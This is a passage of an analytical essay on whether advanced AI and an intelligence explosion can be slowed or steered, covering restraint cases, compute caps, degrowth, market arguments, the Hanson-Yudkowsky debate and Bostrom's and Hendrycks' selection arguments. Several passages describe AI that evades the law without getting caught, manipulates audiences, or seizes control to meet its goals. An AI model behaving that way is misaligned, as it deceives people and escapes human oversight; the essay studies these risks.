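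Maas considers five tests for deciding which societies should count as evidence and rejects them all. The most tempting test counts only societies that contributed to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that under capitalism, economic pressure makes the path of technology more regular than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what made industrialization possible. Earlier choices about mining mattered most if the key was cheap coal, but the printing press mattered most if it was the exchange of ideas. Maas would therefore admit evidence from many kinds of society and weigh each case on its merits.

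This is a good reply to the claim that each problem has only one efficient solution. It is a weaker reply to the argument from competition, because unusual ways of life often survived because no stronger rival could reach them, and hardly any country is that isolated today. Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case if they dropped the Aztec example and relied on Dafoe's mechanism, in which rivalry between states limits those states to a narrow range of technologies.

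### Technologies that people refused

Printing presses, industrial machines and encryption software already existed when governments tried to control them. Their spread is evidence about how hard it is to contain an invention, but not much evidence about whether people can decide not to develop one. We need cases of technological restraint, where people passed up a real advantage, to answer that second question.

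These cases are hard to count because unbuilt machines leave few traces, and people can easily say that an abandoned project was never worthwhile. Drago accuses Mechanize of making its claim unfalsifiable in this way, by assuming that any technology that appears had a decisive advantage and any that doesn't had too small a one. A fair test requires estimating the advantage without relying on whether the technology was built. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* provides such estimates for a few cases.

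Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. In the 1990s, many people expected it very soon. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls a March 1998 magazine cover of a blond child with the caption "I was born in 1999. I am a clone." More than 25 years later, many countries that agree on little else have similar restrictions on human cloning.

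But cloning offers little to anyone who needs quick returns. A perfect copy of a brilliant scientist would need about 25 years to grow up and train, and might not become a scientist. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would need almost 11 times the original cost back by then. Some states might wait that long, but no company facing bankruptcy next year would. People had strong moral objections to cloning and gave up very little by acting on them, so the case is weak evidence about whether they could refuse something that pays within months.

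Several countries gave up a real advantage when they rejected nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that they passed up benefits of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives saved each year. The estimate of lives saved is plausible because nuclear power is generally safer than fossil fuels, as Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants.

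Barnett and colleagues reply that refusing nuclear power was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric power can largely replace it. The figures support them. Losing $10 billion a year makes a country with a $4 trillion economy 0.25% poorer. A rival growing two percentage points faster would open a gap of that size in about six weeks and then keep widening it. The rejection of nuclear power shows that voters will accept a modest permanent loss, but not that they would accept slower growth that left them further behind a rival every year.

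In vaccine challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which can show whether a vaccine works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that forgoing these trials during the Covid pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths. Its explanation is that ethics boards get the blame if a volunteer dies but not if thousands of people die during a delay.

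This case is the hardest of these for Barnett and colleagues to explain. The benefit was enormous and would have come within months, and ordinary trials were a poor substitute because the point was to save time. The estimate is uncertain, since factories might not have been able to supply the vaccines much earlier anyway. The restraint also lasted only until the ordinary trials ended and the vaccines arrived. Still, the case shows that institutions can hold back something very valuable when the people in charge are blamed for acting but not for waiting. No one currently has the kind of authority over AI development that regulators have over medicine.

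Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues cite to show that states cannot resist a unique military advantage, are mixed evidence for that claim. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them, and only nine countries have such weapons today. Many of the others could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency also offers help with civilian nuclear power and withholds it from countries that it finds are seeking weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

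Restraint therefore did much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at preventing the first one. This distinction may be crucial for AI. A world with nine nuclear powers is probably safer than one with 35, but if a single lab can start an intelligence explosion, persuading three-quarters of the labs to stop only changes which lab starts it.

AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere. Nuclear-powered aircraft, which the United States abandoned, needed years of expensive work before they could be useful, and depended on one government for money. AI companies can sell every intermediate version and turn to other investors if one withdraws. The history of restraint is a good reason to reject the claim that people always build whatever gives them an advantage, but it contains no clear case in which competitors permanently gave up something as immediately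 useful as AI.

### Assisting people or replacing them

Drago thinks societies could steer AI toward helping workers even if they cannot stop it. Drago's example is solar power, which governments subsidized long before it could compete with coal. Its price fell as production grew and manufacturers learned from experience. Drago would similarly subsidize AI that learns one person's knowledge and works only for that person, as well as narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Because individual customers outnumber companies, the makers of such tools might also get feedback and improve them faster.

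Solar power is good evidence that public money can change which technology succeeds. But solar and coal produce the same electricity, whereas a tool that assists workers still requires a paid worker. In the long run, the tool and worker together can compete only if the worker adds more value than their wages cost. That could become difficult if, as in Hanson's model, the cost of a machine that does the same job halves every two years.

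Laws and customers' preferences can still reserve some jobs for people. For most other commercial work, full automation seems likely once machines can do everything the worker does. Drago mainly disputes how soon that will happen, and warns that the opportunity for people to use tools that help them compete may not last. If automation takes away many people's incomes first, they will no longer be able to pay for those tools.

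### Chosen and evolutionary futures

Someone can reject inevitability and still doubt that people will decide what happens. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or became farmers.

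A chosen future can include plenty of competition, as long as someone with the power to stop it has decided to keep it. A government might, for example, deliberately let companies compete for customers because that serves its citizens. The choice doesn't have to be democratic, since a small group could make it for everyone else.

Assadi describes three ways to escape competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to bad outcomes. Strong agreements between independent states could do the same. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals and live as it liked, as the Andaman Islanders did before ships could reach them.

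If none of these exists, Assadi assumes that competition will decide. This gives a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither)

If each of the three has a 50% chance of failing to appear, the minimum is 12.5%. If that chance is 80%, the minimum is about 51%. For the minimum to fall below 1%, each would need about a 78% chance of appearing even if the earlier ones had not. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and do nothing. It could also be lower if people went extinct first, or if competition is weaker than Assadi assumes.

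A Singularity could produce a world government. Industrialization took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from 15% to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. A 75% share might still be enough to dictate terms to everyone else. Competition would then have driven the world into a Singularity and ended there, and one government, or whoever controlled its AI, would choose what came next.

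Agreements between states have sometimes worked without any authority above them. Countries jointly limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. On a much smaller scale, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot a day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers could watch each other for cheating.

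Cheating is much harder to detect when it involves software. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly approved fakes. The winning program let an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A treaty on AI would face the same problem if it relied on software to inspect software. Assadi suggests that countries could also deposit large sums and forfeit them if they broke an agreement, but someone would still have to detect the violation.

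### Slowing AI in 2026

The White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not restrain AI development, because it sets no limit on its speed. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November could go further. Congress has an authority over American companies that no one has over countries, so it could make all of these companies slow down together, and none would fall behind another American lab.

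A national law would not end the race with China, and in October President Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety. The United States could still slow down alone if it were far enough ahead, or if its defenses were strong enough that falling behind would not endanger it. Nuclear weapons may provide some of that protection today, but less if superhuman AI made it possible to block missiles.

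Beliefs about inevitability affect these decisions. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. An official who believes that China will build superhuman AI whatever happens has little reason to offer a deal, and Chinese officials who see this have little reason to expect one, so the belief can help make itself true. Giving up the belief would not remove the danger, because a country that slowed down in the false hope that its rival would follow could end up worse off.

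Any agreement would also have to specify what it limits. Computing power is an obvious candidate because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that inspectors can count. The simplest rule would cap the computing power a lab may use to train any one model.

Better algorithms would weaken that limit over time. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that they make AI three times as efficient every year. If a government forbade training runs above 10^26 operations and that rate continued, then after five years the largest permitted training run would produce a model as capable as one that would take 243 times as much computing power to train today. To keep capability constant, the government would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10^23 operations after five years.

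This calculation may exaggerate the problem. By Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, most past efficiency gains depended on models getting bigger, and the rest came to only about 9% a year. If a limit stopped models from growing, efficiency gains might slow to about that rate. A permitted model would then become only about 1.5 times as efficient in five years, and the government could go much longer without changing the limit.

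A limit on the total number of chips a lab can use would probably work better than a limit on each training run. Labs need chips to test new algorithms as well as to train finished models. With fewer chips, they would find improvements more slowly, unless AI researchers learned to get the same results from much smaller experiments. Such a limit would also restrict ordinary business use of AI, because the same chips can switch between customer service and research. It would therefore be far more expensive than a limit on training, and much harder to get companies and governments to accept.

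Governments could instead set limits on what models can do. They would not then have to guess how efficient algorithms will become. But a lab may not know a model is over the limit until after training it, and by then its staff know how to build another.

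## Would different economic institutions lead somewhere else?

A limit on chips or training runs would leave companies with the same incentives to want more of both. Some critics would rather change those incentives. Ecological economists want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, while more conventional economists would adjust taxes and research funding. Others think open markets are the best protection people have.

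### Superintelligence in a free market

Most writing about dangerous AI concerns machines that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagines that engineers have solved that problem. In his thought experiment, superintelligent machines serve firms perfectly, governments hardly interfere with markets, and technology has almost no limits. He concludes that the outcome could still be very bad for nearly everyone.

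The argument builds on Metcalfe's idea that faster-growing firms take over a market. Firms need money to grow, and Pueyo follows economists who think they depend heavily on earnings they keep for themselves. Competition should then favor the firms that keep the most. For a whole economy, these retained earnings are

RE = F − w × L − (i + δ) × K − g

where F is output, w is wages, L is labor, and K is capital, including intelligent machines. Households that own or lend capital receive i for each unit of it in dividends and interest, δ (delta) is the rate at which capital wears out, and g is taxes. Output also depends on natural resources and the state of the environment.

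Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms own capital worth 1,000 and produce 400 a year. They pay 200 in wages, 50 to owners and lenders, 50 to replace worn-out equipment and 60 in taxes. That leaves 40, so their capital can grow by 4% a year. If they paid owners and lenders nothing, it could grow by 9%. If machines also did all the work at no extra cost and nobody collected taxes, it could grow by 35%. A rival might avoid any of these payments to people or governments and so grow faster.

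Pueyo expects wages to fall to zero if machines do everything better and more cheaply, but he doesn't assume they will. Machines need minerals that are running out, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, so people might stay cheaper for simple work. Managers and scientists would still lose their jobs. AI could also make advertising so effective that people become addicted to consumption and work, and accept wages that barely keep them alive.

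Owners would fare no better, because a firm that pays dividends to households grows more slowly than one owned by other firms or by nobody. Owners may not be needed to decide where capital should go, which might otherwise justify their share. Pueyo cites estimates that automated systems already accounted for half to two-thirds of American share trading. Governments would exist mainly to serve markets and would have to negotiate their taxes with firms.

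If hardly any people had money, firms would sell mostly to other firms that wanted to expand. The economy could then keep growing without benefiting anyone.

Bostrom argues that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. Pueyo replies that whether it would depends on what they need to buy. The growth might consist of online services while land and energy stayed scarce, and people would then have to outbid machines for both. Someone whose income triples while food becomes ten times as expensive can buy less than a third as much food as before.

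### Would owners really lose out?

Pueyo hopes for reform because he thinks superintelligent firms would ruin their owners too. Rich people can protect themselves from pollution or poverty, but if they can't protect themselves from these firms, they have a selfish reason to support change.

This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Real firms don't reliably maximize growth, and many large ones pay dividends every year. Pueyo could answer that thriftier rivals will eventually replace them, but that may take a long time. If firms earn 10% a year on their capital and most pay out half of those earnings, a group that pays out nothing grows five percentage points faster and needs about 92 years to go from 1% of the market to half.

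Selection would work faster if AI raised the return on capital to 50%. The thrifty firms would then grow 25 points faster and need only 18 years to go from 1% of the market to half. But at such high returns, owners could live very well on a tiny share of their company's capital. Taking out 0.1% of a trillion-dollar company's capital each year gives them $1 billion. An otherwise identical company with no owners would grow only 0.1 points faster, and a group of such companies would need about 4,600 years to make the same gain in market share. Competition therefore favors patient owners, but companies with no owners have almost no advantage over them.

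The AI industry also gets much of its money from outside funding. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm because it needed far more capital than donors gave. So far, the need to raise money has favored companies that promise investors a return, which is the opposite of what Pueyo's model predicts.

He also argues from ecology that people who lived off superintelligent firms would be like parasites, which feed on organisms that exceed them in information and control. Parasites die in large numbers and survive by producing many offspring, which shareholders cannot do. The comparison proves little, because property law has never required shareholders to be smarter than the company. If the law stopped protecting owners, they would face worse dangers than losing their dividends.

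The prediction about wages is more convincing. In the example above, firms pay wages equal to 20% of the value of their capital each year. A group of firms that replaced its workers with free machines would grow 20 percentage points a year faster, and could go from 1% of the market to 50% in 23 years.

### Degrowth as an alternative

Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, which means using less energy and material, sharing wealth more equally and giving up economic growth as a goal. He doubts that governments could simply set minimum rules and let firms compete within them, because the rules would have to cover a huge variety of software that nobody can yet describe. Nuclear weapons inspectors, by comparison, deal with physical objects. He also expects economies to become harder to reform as they come to depend on AI.

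Pueyo would rather change what makes a firm successful. One tool is the "common good balance sheet", proposed by the Austrian writer Christian Felber. Firms report on their social and environmental performance, independent auditors check the results, and customers and public agencies use them to decide whom to buy from. Pueyo suggests adding an indicator for how dangerous a firm's software is. Firms that paid well and used few resources would then attract more buyers, so selection would continue but spread different business practices.

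This is a clever use of the evolutionary argument, but it works only if enough buyers care and auditors can recognize dangerous software. Pueyo doubted ordinary regulation because dangerous software is hard to recognize.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* applies this approach to today's AI industry. It proposes limiting the energy or computing power that AI may use, and either turning the leading labs into nonprofits or replacing them with an international institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It also recommends tools that people control over AI agents that act independently.

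Gan's model gives some support to removing the profit motive from AI development. Without a commercial prize for speed, the three labs in the model slow down and catastrophe becomes much less likely. But a nonprofit lab could still badly want to be first, out of pride or because it trusted nobody else with the technology. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it joined the race. A single international laboratory would avoid this problem if no country ran a secret program.

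The paper also proposes that AI should "satisfice", which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximizing one thing such as GDP. It compares this with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. An AI that only had to provide enough for everyone would have less reason to use up the planet. But it might still have reason to seize control if that was the surest way to guarantee that everyone always had enough.

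Politics is a more immediate obstacle. In a 2024 book on growth, the economist Daniel Susskind questioned whether degrowth was politically possible and whether it was just "a recession with a human face". *A response to Daniel Susskind* (Parrique, 2025) defends degrowth against both charges. Critics also worry that when an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. The resulting conflicts could make it harder to agree on anything, including rules for AI.

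Even a country whose voters supported degrowth would have to consider its rivals. If its output stayed constant while a rival that started at the same size grew by 2% a year, the rival's economy would be about 22% larger after ten years, which many voters might accept. If AI let the rival grow by 30% a year, its economy would be about 14 times as large. Stopping growth would therefore be tolerable if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but very dangerous if it brings explosive growth, which is the case that worries Pueyo.

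If one country stopped pursuing growth, the effect on the others would depend on which country it was. Spain's decision would barely affect the leading AI labs. The United States could slow AI considerably because so many of those labs are American, but it also has the most to lose if China continues. Pueyo accepts that countries would have to change the rules of the world economy together, and hopes that a few members of the elite could start a snowball effect. The warnings in Anthropic's own prospectus might persuade them to try, though fear of losing their dividends probably won't.

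### Kurzweil's case for open markets

Kurzweil has more faith in markets. In 2005, as Pueyo notes, he argued that an open free-market system gives the best chance of keeping AI in line with human interests, because technology advances in small steps and customers have to accept each one. He expected AI to reflect human values because it would come from many separate projects and become part of people's daily lives, and eventually of their bodies. Secret government programs, he thought, would drive other work underground and favor dangerous uses. He admitted that his strategy was vague and might fail, but he thought no purely technical safeguard could contain an intelligence greater than its designers'.

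Markets correct some faults quickly. A company whose AI insults customers or invents facts will lose business. But customers can reject only the faults they notice, and they have little reason to reject a product that mainly harms other people. An advertiser may even pay extra for an AI that manipulates its audience. The firms in Pueyo's thought experiment come to dominate by passing every market test.

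Kurzweil's argument also depends on progress coming in small steps. During a rapid intelligence explosion, a lab might build several generations of AI before selling any, so customers would have no chance to object.

Another difficulty is that markets give more weight to the values of people with more money. Someone with $1 million to spend has as much influence on what companies make as 1,000 people with $1,000 each. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, accuses Kurzweil and technology executives of ignoring this. They describe AI as an evolutionary process that nobody directs and promise that people will escape death by merging with machines, but they don't explain who would get to merge or who would decide. Davis argues that this story helps corporations gain authority over society without answering to voters.

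That is a fair criticism of how some people promote the Singularity, but we can infer little from their motives about whether it will happen. In 2021 Davis called general AI a "distant and speculative possibility", and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Another argument for markets, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that they can process more information than any planner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that advanced AI could remove this advantage. AI systems might work out how to meet people's needs with the fewest resources, and citizens could then vote on the options. But planners also need honest information, which more computing power would not guarantee. A hospital that expects to receive whatever it asks for, for example, has good reason to exaggerate its needs. Whoever controlled the planning system would also have great power over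 everyone else.

### Turning invention toward workers

Governments can influence what companies invent without replacing markets. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change starts from the observation that inventors work on what they expect to be profitable. They favor tools that use plentiful inputs, because they can sell more of those tools, and tools that save on scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive.

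The balance between these motives depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a model that Acemoglu published in 2002, technology that makes machines more productive, relative to technology that makes workers more productive, settles at a level proportional to

(machines / workers)^(σ − 1)

If σ is 2, doubling the number of machines per worker doubles this ratio, so inventors focus even more on machines. If σ is 0.5, the same change lowers the ratio by 29%, because workers have become so scarce that it pays to make each one more productive. The elasticity between equipment and workers is probably below 1, which suggests that inventors will increasingly try to make workers more productive.

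But in this version, machines never take over workers' tasks. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added that possibility, so a shortage of workers also gives firms a reason to replace people. They tested this by comparing countries that were aging at different rates, because an older population leaves factories short of the middle-aged workers who do much of the manual work. They found that countries that were aging faster used more robots and invented more automation technology. Aging accounted for roughly a third of the differences in robot use between countries. Countries differ in many other ways, but robot-related activity was also higher in American regions that were aging faster.

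Taxes can push companies in the same direction. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at 25.5–33.5%, and software and equipment at about 5%. If a worker costs $90,000 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $100,000, a 30% tax on labor and a 5% tax on machines bring the worker's cost to $117,000 and the machine's to $105,000. The company buys the machine even though the worker is cheaper before tax.

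A government that wanted more tools for workers could make the two tax rates more equal. It could pay for research on software that helps nurses and teachers, much as governments paid for early solar power. Public hospitals and schools could also promise to buy such software, which would give inventors a large market.

Barnett and colleagues would reply that full automation will eventually happen anyway. If the cost of a machine halves every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, a tax that doubles its price delays the switch by only two years, and a tax that makes it 16 times as expensive delays the switch by only eight. Acemoglu's theory offers a partial answer, because machines get cheaper through research, and their cost would fall more slowly if researchers worked on something else.

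That answer is weaker for AI than for industrial robots. The same general model can help a programmer write code or write it alone, so research that makes it a better assistant also makes it better able to replace the programmer. Taxes and research funding could probably still give workers more time and affect which jobs change first. They would have much less effect on the automation of AI research, because lower payroll taxes will not persuade a lab to keep human researchers if it hopes to beat its rivals by a few months.

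### One winner or many?

An industry's structure also affects what kind of Singularity it could produce. In late 2008 Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a very rapid increase in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many firms to share the improvements and grow together.

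Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, and to keep them secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Douglas Engelbart was the closest real example Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the future of computing far better than almost anyone else. Yet his tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

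Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would differ from Engelbart's tools, which never improved the brains of the people using them. Science and technology have advanced rapidly, but the brains doing the work have kept much the same design. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the mind doing the research as well as the research itself. Yudkowsky also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence without hitting steeply diminishing returns, since a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that the size ratio was far from enough to show this.

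They also disagreed about whether one AI's improvements could spread to others. Yudkowsky expected differently designed AIs to have great trouble exchanging what they had learned, because each would represent the world in its own way. He thought an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so the benefits would stay with the AI that made the change. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then converge on common standards. He also thought a mind needs a vast amount of accumulated knowledge, which no isolated project could produce.

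Hanson listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap tends to be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, or if competitors use the same standards or depend on one another for supplies.

He also suggested that rivals buy shares in each other, and illustrated this with the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers who lend money to countries. When one country threatens another, a banker can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting a war. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take fewer risks when they care less about who wins, so such arrangements could help. Google has invested in Anthropic, although a small stake would reduce enmity only a little. The shares would also be worthless if the winner's AI ended the system of property that gave them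 value.

### The AI industry in 2026

Today's AI differs from what either Hanson or Yudkowsky described. Hanson was right that AI would need a large inheritance of human knowledge, since companies train their models on enormous amounts of human writing. But he thought that computer copies of human brains might well come first. Yudkowsky was right that a single system would learn many kinds of work, and that general ability would not have to be built by combining specialized programs. But he rejected neural networks, which all the leading models now use, and expected a few deep insights to matter more than large amounts of data. He later acknowledged that deep learning had become general much sooner than he argued in the debate.

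The market so far looks more like the one Hanson described, though with fewer and larger firms. Anthropic's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Information also leaks constantly between companies as researchers change employers. A company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model even if the two have different designs, which makes sharing easier than Yudkowsky expected. Companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the best of these are only months behind the leaders.

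Labs that compete closely before an intelligence explosion may not stay close during one. Suppose two labs follow the accelerating path in Li and colleagues' model, with one starting four months after the other. In this model, capability first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
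|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 13 | 4.1 | 3.2 times |
| 16 | 128 | 13 | 10 times |
| 18 | 3,400 | 32 | 106 times |

If both labs kept doubling their capability every 4.5 months, a lab with a four-month lead would always be about 1.9 times as capable as its rival. If growth accelerated, the same lead would eventually make it a hundred times as capable. A market could therefore fit Hanson's description for more than a year and then quickly come to fit Yudkowsky's.

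Leaks and open-weight models would not necessarily prevent this. A company that copied everything the leader did, always four months later, would be in the same position as the rival in the table. It could keep up only if copying sped up along with AI progress.

Physical limits might keep the labs closer together. If every generation of AI takes at least several weeks to train, as Ord expects, the leader's advantage would widen more slowly. The leader would also need to buy more chips and electricity from other companies. Hanson had this kind of dependence in mind, since suppliers could demand a share of the gains or sell to the leader's rivals. Suppliers would have less protection in a software intelligence explosion, because the leader could do without more chips.

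Hanson pointed out that even a takeoff lasting two years might give other people a year to notice and stop it. Yudkowsky replied that organizations have kept secrets for that long. A leading lab today would find such a secret harder to keep, because it has thousands of employees and its investors want regular news. But outsiders would have to recognize the acceleration before the leader's advantage became too large, and Li and colleagues show that the evidence could come late.

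In Gan's model, a race between two labs is safer than one between three, so breaking up AI companies could make the race more dangerous. But merging them would leave fewer rivals that could expose or resist a reckless leader. Open-weight models give far more people access to AI and make it harder for one company to control the technology, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

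## If selection sets the course, where does it lead?

Competition between AI companies can keep any one of them from gaining too much power, but it also spreads whatever helps a company or a machine grow, whether or not people like the result. Pueyo describes an economy that grows without benefiting anyone, and other writers have imagined stranger outcomes, including a future with no conscious beings.

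### Is past progress a good sign?

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticized the view that we can expect evolution to keep producing good things because it has produced minds, science and longer lives. He called this view Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before intelligent life evolves. Any intelligent observers would live on one of the other planets and see a long record of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they could not infer from it how reliable evolution is.

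This argument covers only the progress that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. People without antibiotics or high incomes could have wondered about evolution, so those gains are still some evidence that things tend to improve.

Bostrom also argues that recent gains may depend on temporary conditions. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which is held back because people limit their families and children take years to grow up. But a mind running on a computer could copy itself almost instantly. If such minds doubled in number every month while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its starting level within a year. Copying would slow only when few minds could afford to run another copy.

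Settling space would not help for long. Even if a civilization spread at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only eightfold between year 10 and year 20, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

### What competition could remove

In Bostrom's first scenario, people upload their minds by scanning their brains and running detailed copies on computers. Engineers later learn to separate a mind into parts. An upload can then hire a specialized module to do its arithmetic, and later others to handle language and make decisions about its life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves, like people who knit their own sweaters, work less efficiently and gradually lose ground. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that trade with each other. It could be enormously productive without benefiting anyone, because none of the modules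 would be conscious.

In another scenario, minds remain conscious but have no time for anything except work. People enjoy music, friendship and games because those tastes helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm. If endless repetitive labor helps a mind make more copies of itself, minds with those tastes will become rare.

Parties, humor and art might survive as signals. Animals and people often show off to prove qualities that are hard to see directly, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because uploads would not need to attract mates and could prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. Some signals are also worthless in themselves, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

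The outsourcing scenario depends on whether minds work better when split into separate modules. Companies keep many jobs in-house because dealing with outside suppliers takes time and money. Modules might likewise need to fit each other so closely that whole minds remain most efficient. The scenario also assumes that intelligent work does not require consciousness, and nobody knows whether that is true. Bostrom says there is no strong reason either to expect such outcomes or to rule them out.

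Losing the competition would not necessarily mean dying out, either. Suppose minds that value leisure start with 99% of all wealth and minds that only work start with the rest. The first group's wealth grows at 3% a year and the second's at 8%. After about 97 years the two groups are equally rich. After 200 years the first group owns less than 1% of all wealth, but it is about 370 times as rich as when it started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the workers would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. That judgment seems too harsh if the first group is safe and content, but its safety would depend on a much more powerful group continuing to respect its property.

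### Hanson's society of copied minds

Robin Hanson expects a similar world but views it more favorably. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. Most are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They copy themselves until wages barely cover the cost of running them, and they spend most of their time working. Their economy doubles about every month. Ordinary humans can no longer compete for jobs but can live well if they own enough of the em economy.

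Hanson argues that most ems would find their lives worth living. Most people in history have been poor, and many were still glad to be alive. Ems would also never need to be hungry or sick, and a beautiful virtual home would cost them very little. He adds that our ancestors would have found modern life strange and in some ways immoral, so our discomfort does not prove that the em world would be bad.

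Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly about how easily engineers could take a mind apart. Hanson assumes that brains are so tangled that people could copy them long before learning to redesign them, so ems would keep human feelings, friendships and jokes. Bostrom's first scenario begins once people can redesign them. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, so his optimism about it does not rule out Bostrom's outcome later. AI has so far developed without brain copies, which makes it less likely that human-like minds will do most of the work.

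### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

If competition leads somewhere terrible, Bostrom would change what it rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their own abilities. Minds would then outsource only the tasks where outsourcing helped most.

He doubts that people who value such minds could protect them with private spending alone. Stronger rivals might steal from these people, and each person might leave the expense to others because one contribution would hardly matter. Values can also drift, because even a perfect copy changes as it learns. If 1% of each generation stopped caring about anything but growth, and none changed back, only 37% would still care about anything else after 100 generations. With a new generation every week, this would take less than two years.

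A single country could not solve the problem either, because less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

That conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds. Bostrom defines "singleton" so broadly that the claim comes close to saying that only something able to stop harmful competition everywhere can do so. The examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. A lasting agreement between states, one of Assadi's routes to a chosen future, could qualify too.

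With a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, its neighbors provide a better example, and a rival may eventually overtake it. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and good enough surveillance could keep it in power forever. Trying to create one by force could also start a terrible war. Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, but he did not conclude that people should start building one now. Whether building one would be worth the risk depends on how likely competition is to end badly and how likely a singleton is to turn tyrannical, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

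### Does natural selection apply to AI?

Uploads do not exist, but companies already copy, modify and discard AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favor selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means that an AI's behavior helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends harm. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will want one like it.

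Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI models meet all three conditions, at least loosely.

- **Variation.** Companies build different models, and customers give them different goals and tools. But millions of copies of one model can be identical, and differences usually come from deliberate design rather than random mutation.
- **Inheritance.** Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and often train new models on the output of old ones. They also borrow from rivals and redesign large parts at once, so a model has no clear line of parents.
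- **Differing success.** Customers choose some models over others, and companies copy what sells. Success therefore depends on what people want, or think they are getting.

The population geneticist George Price found an equation for how traits change under these conditions, and Hendrycks relies on it to extend natural selection beyond biology. In words, it is

change in a trait's average = effect of unequal copying + average change between one version and the next

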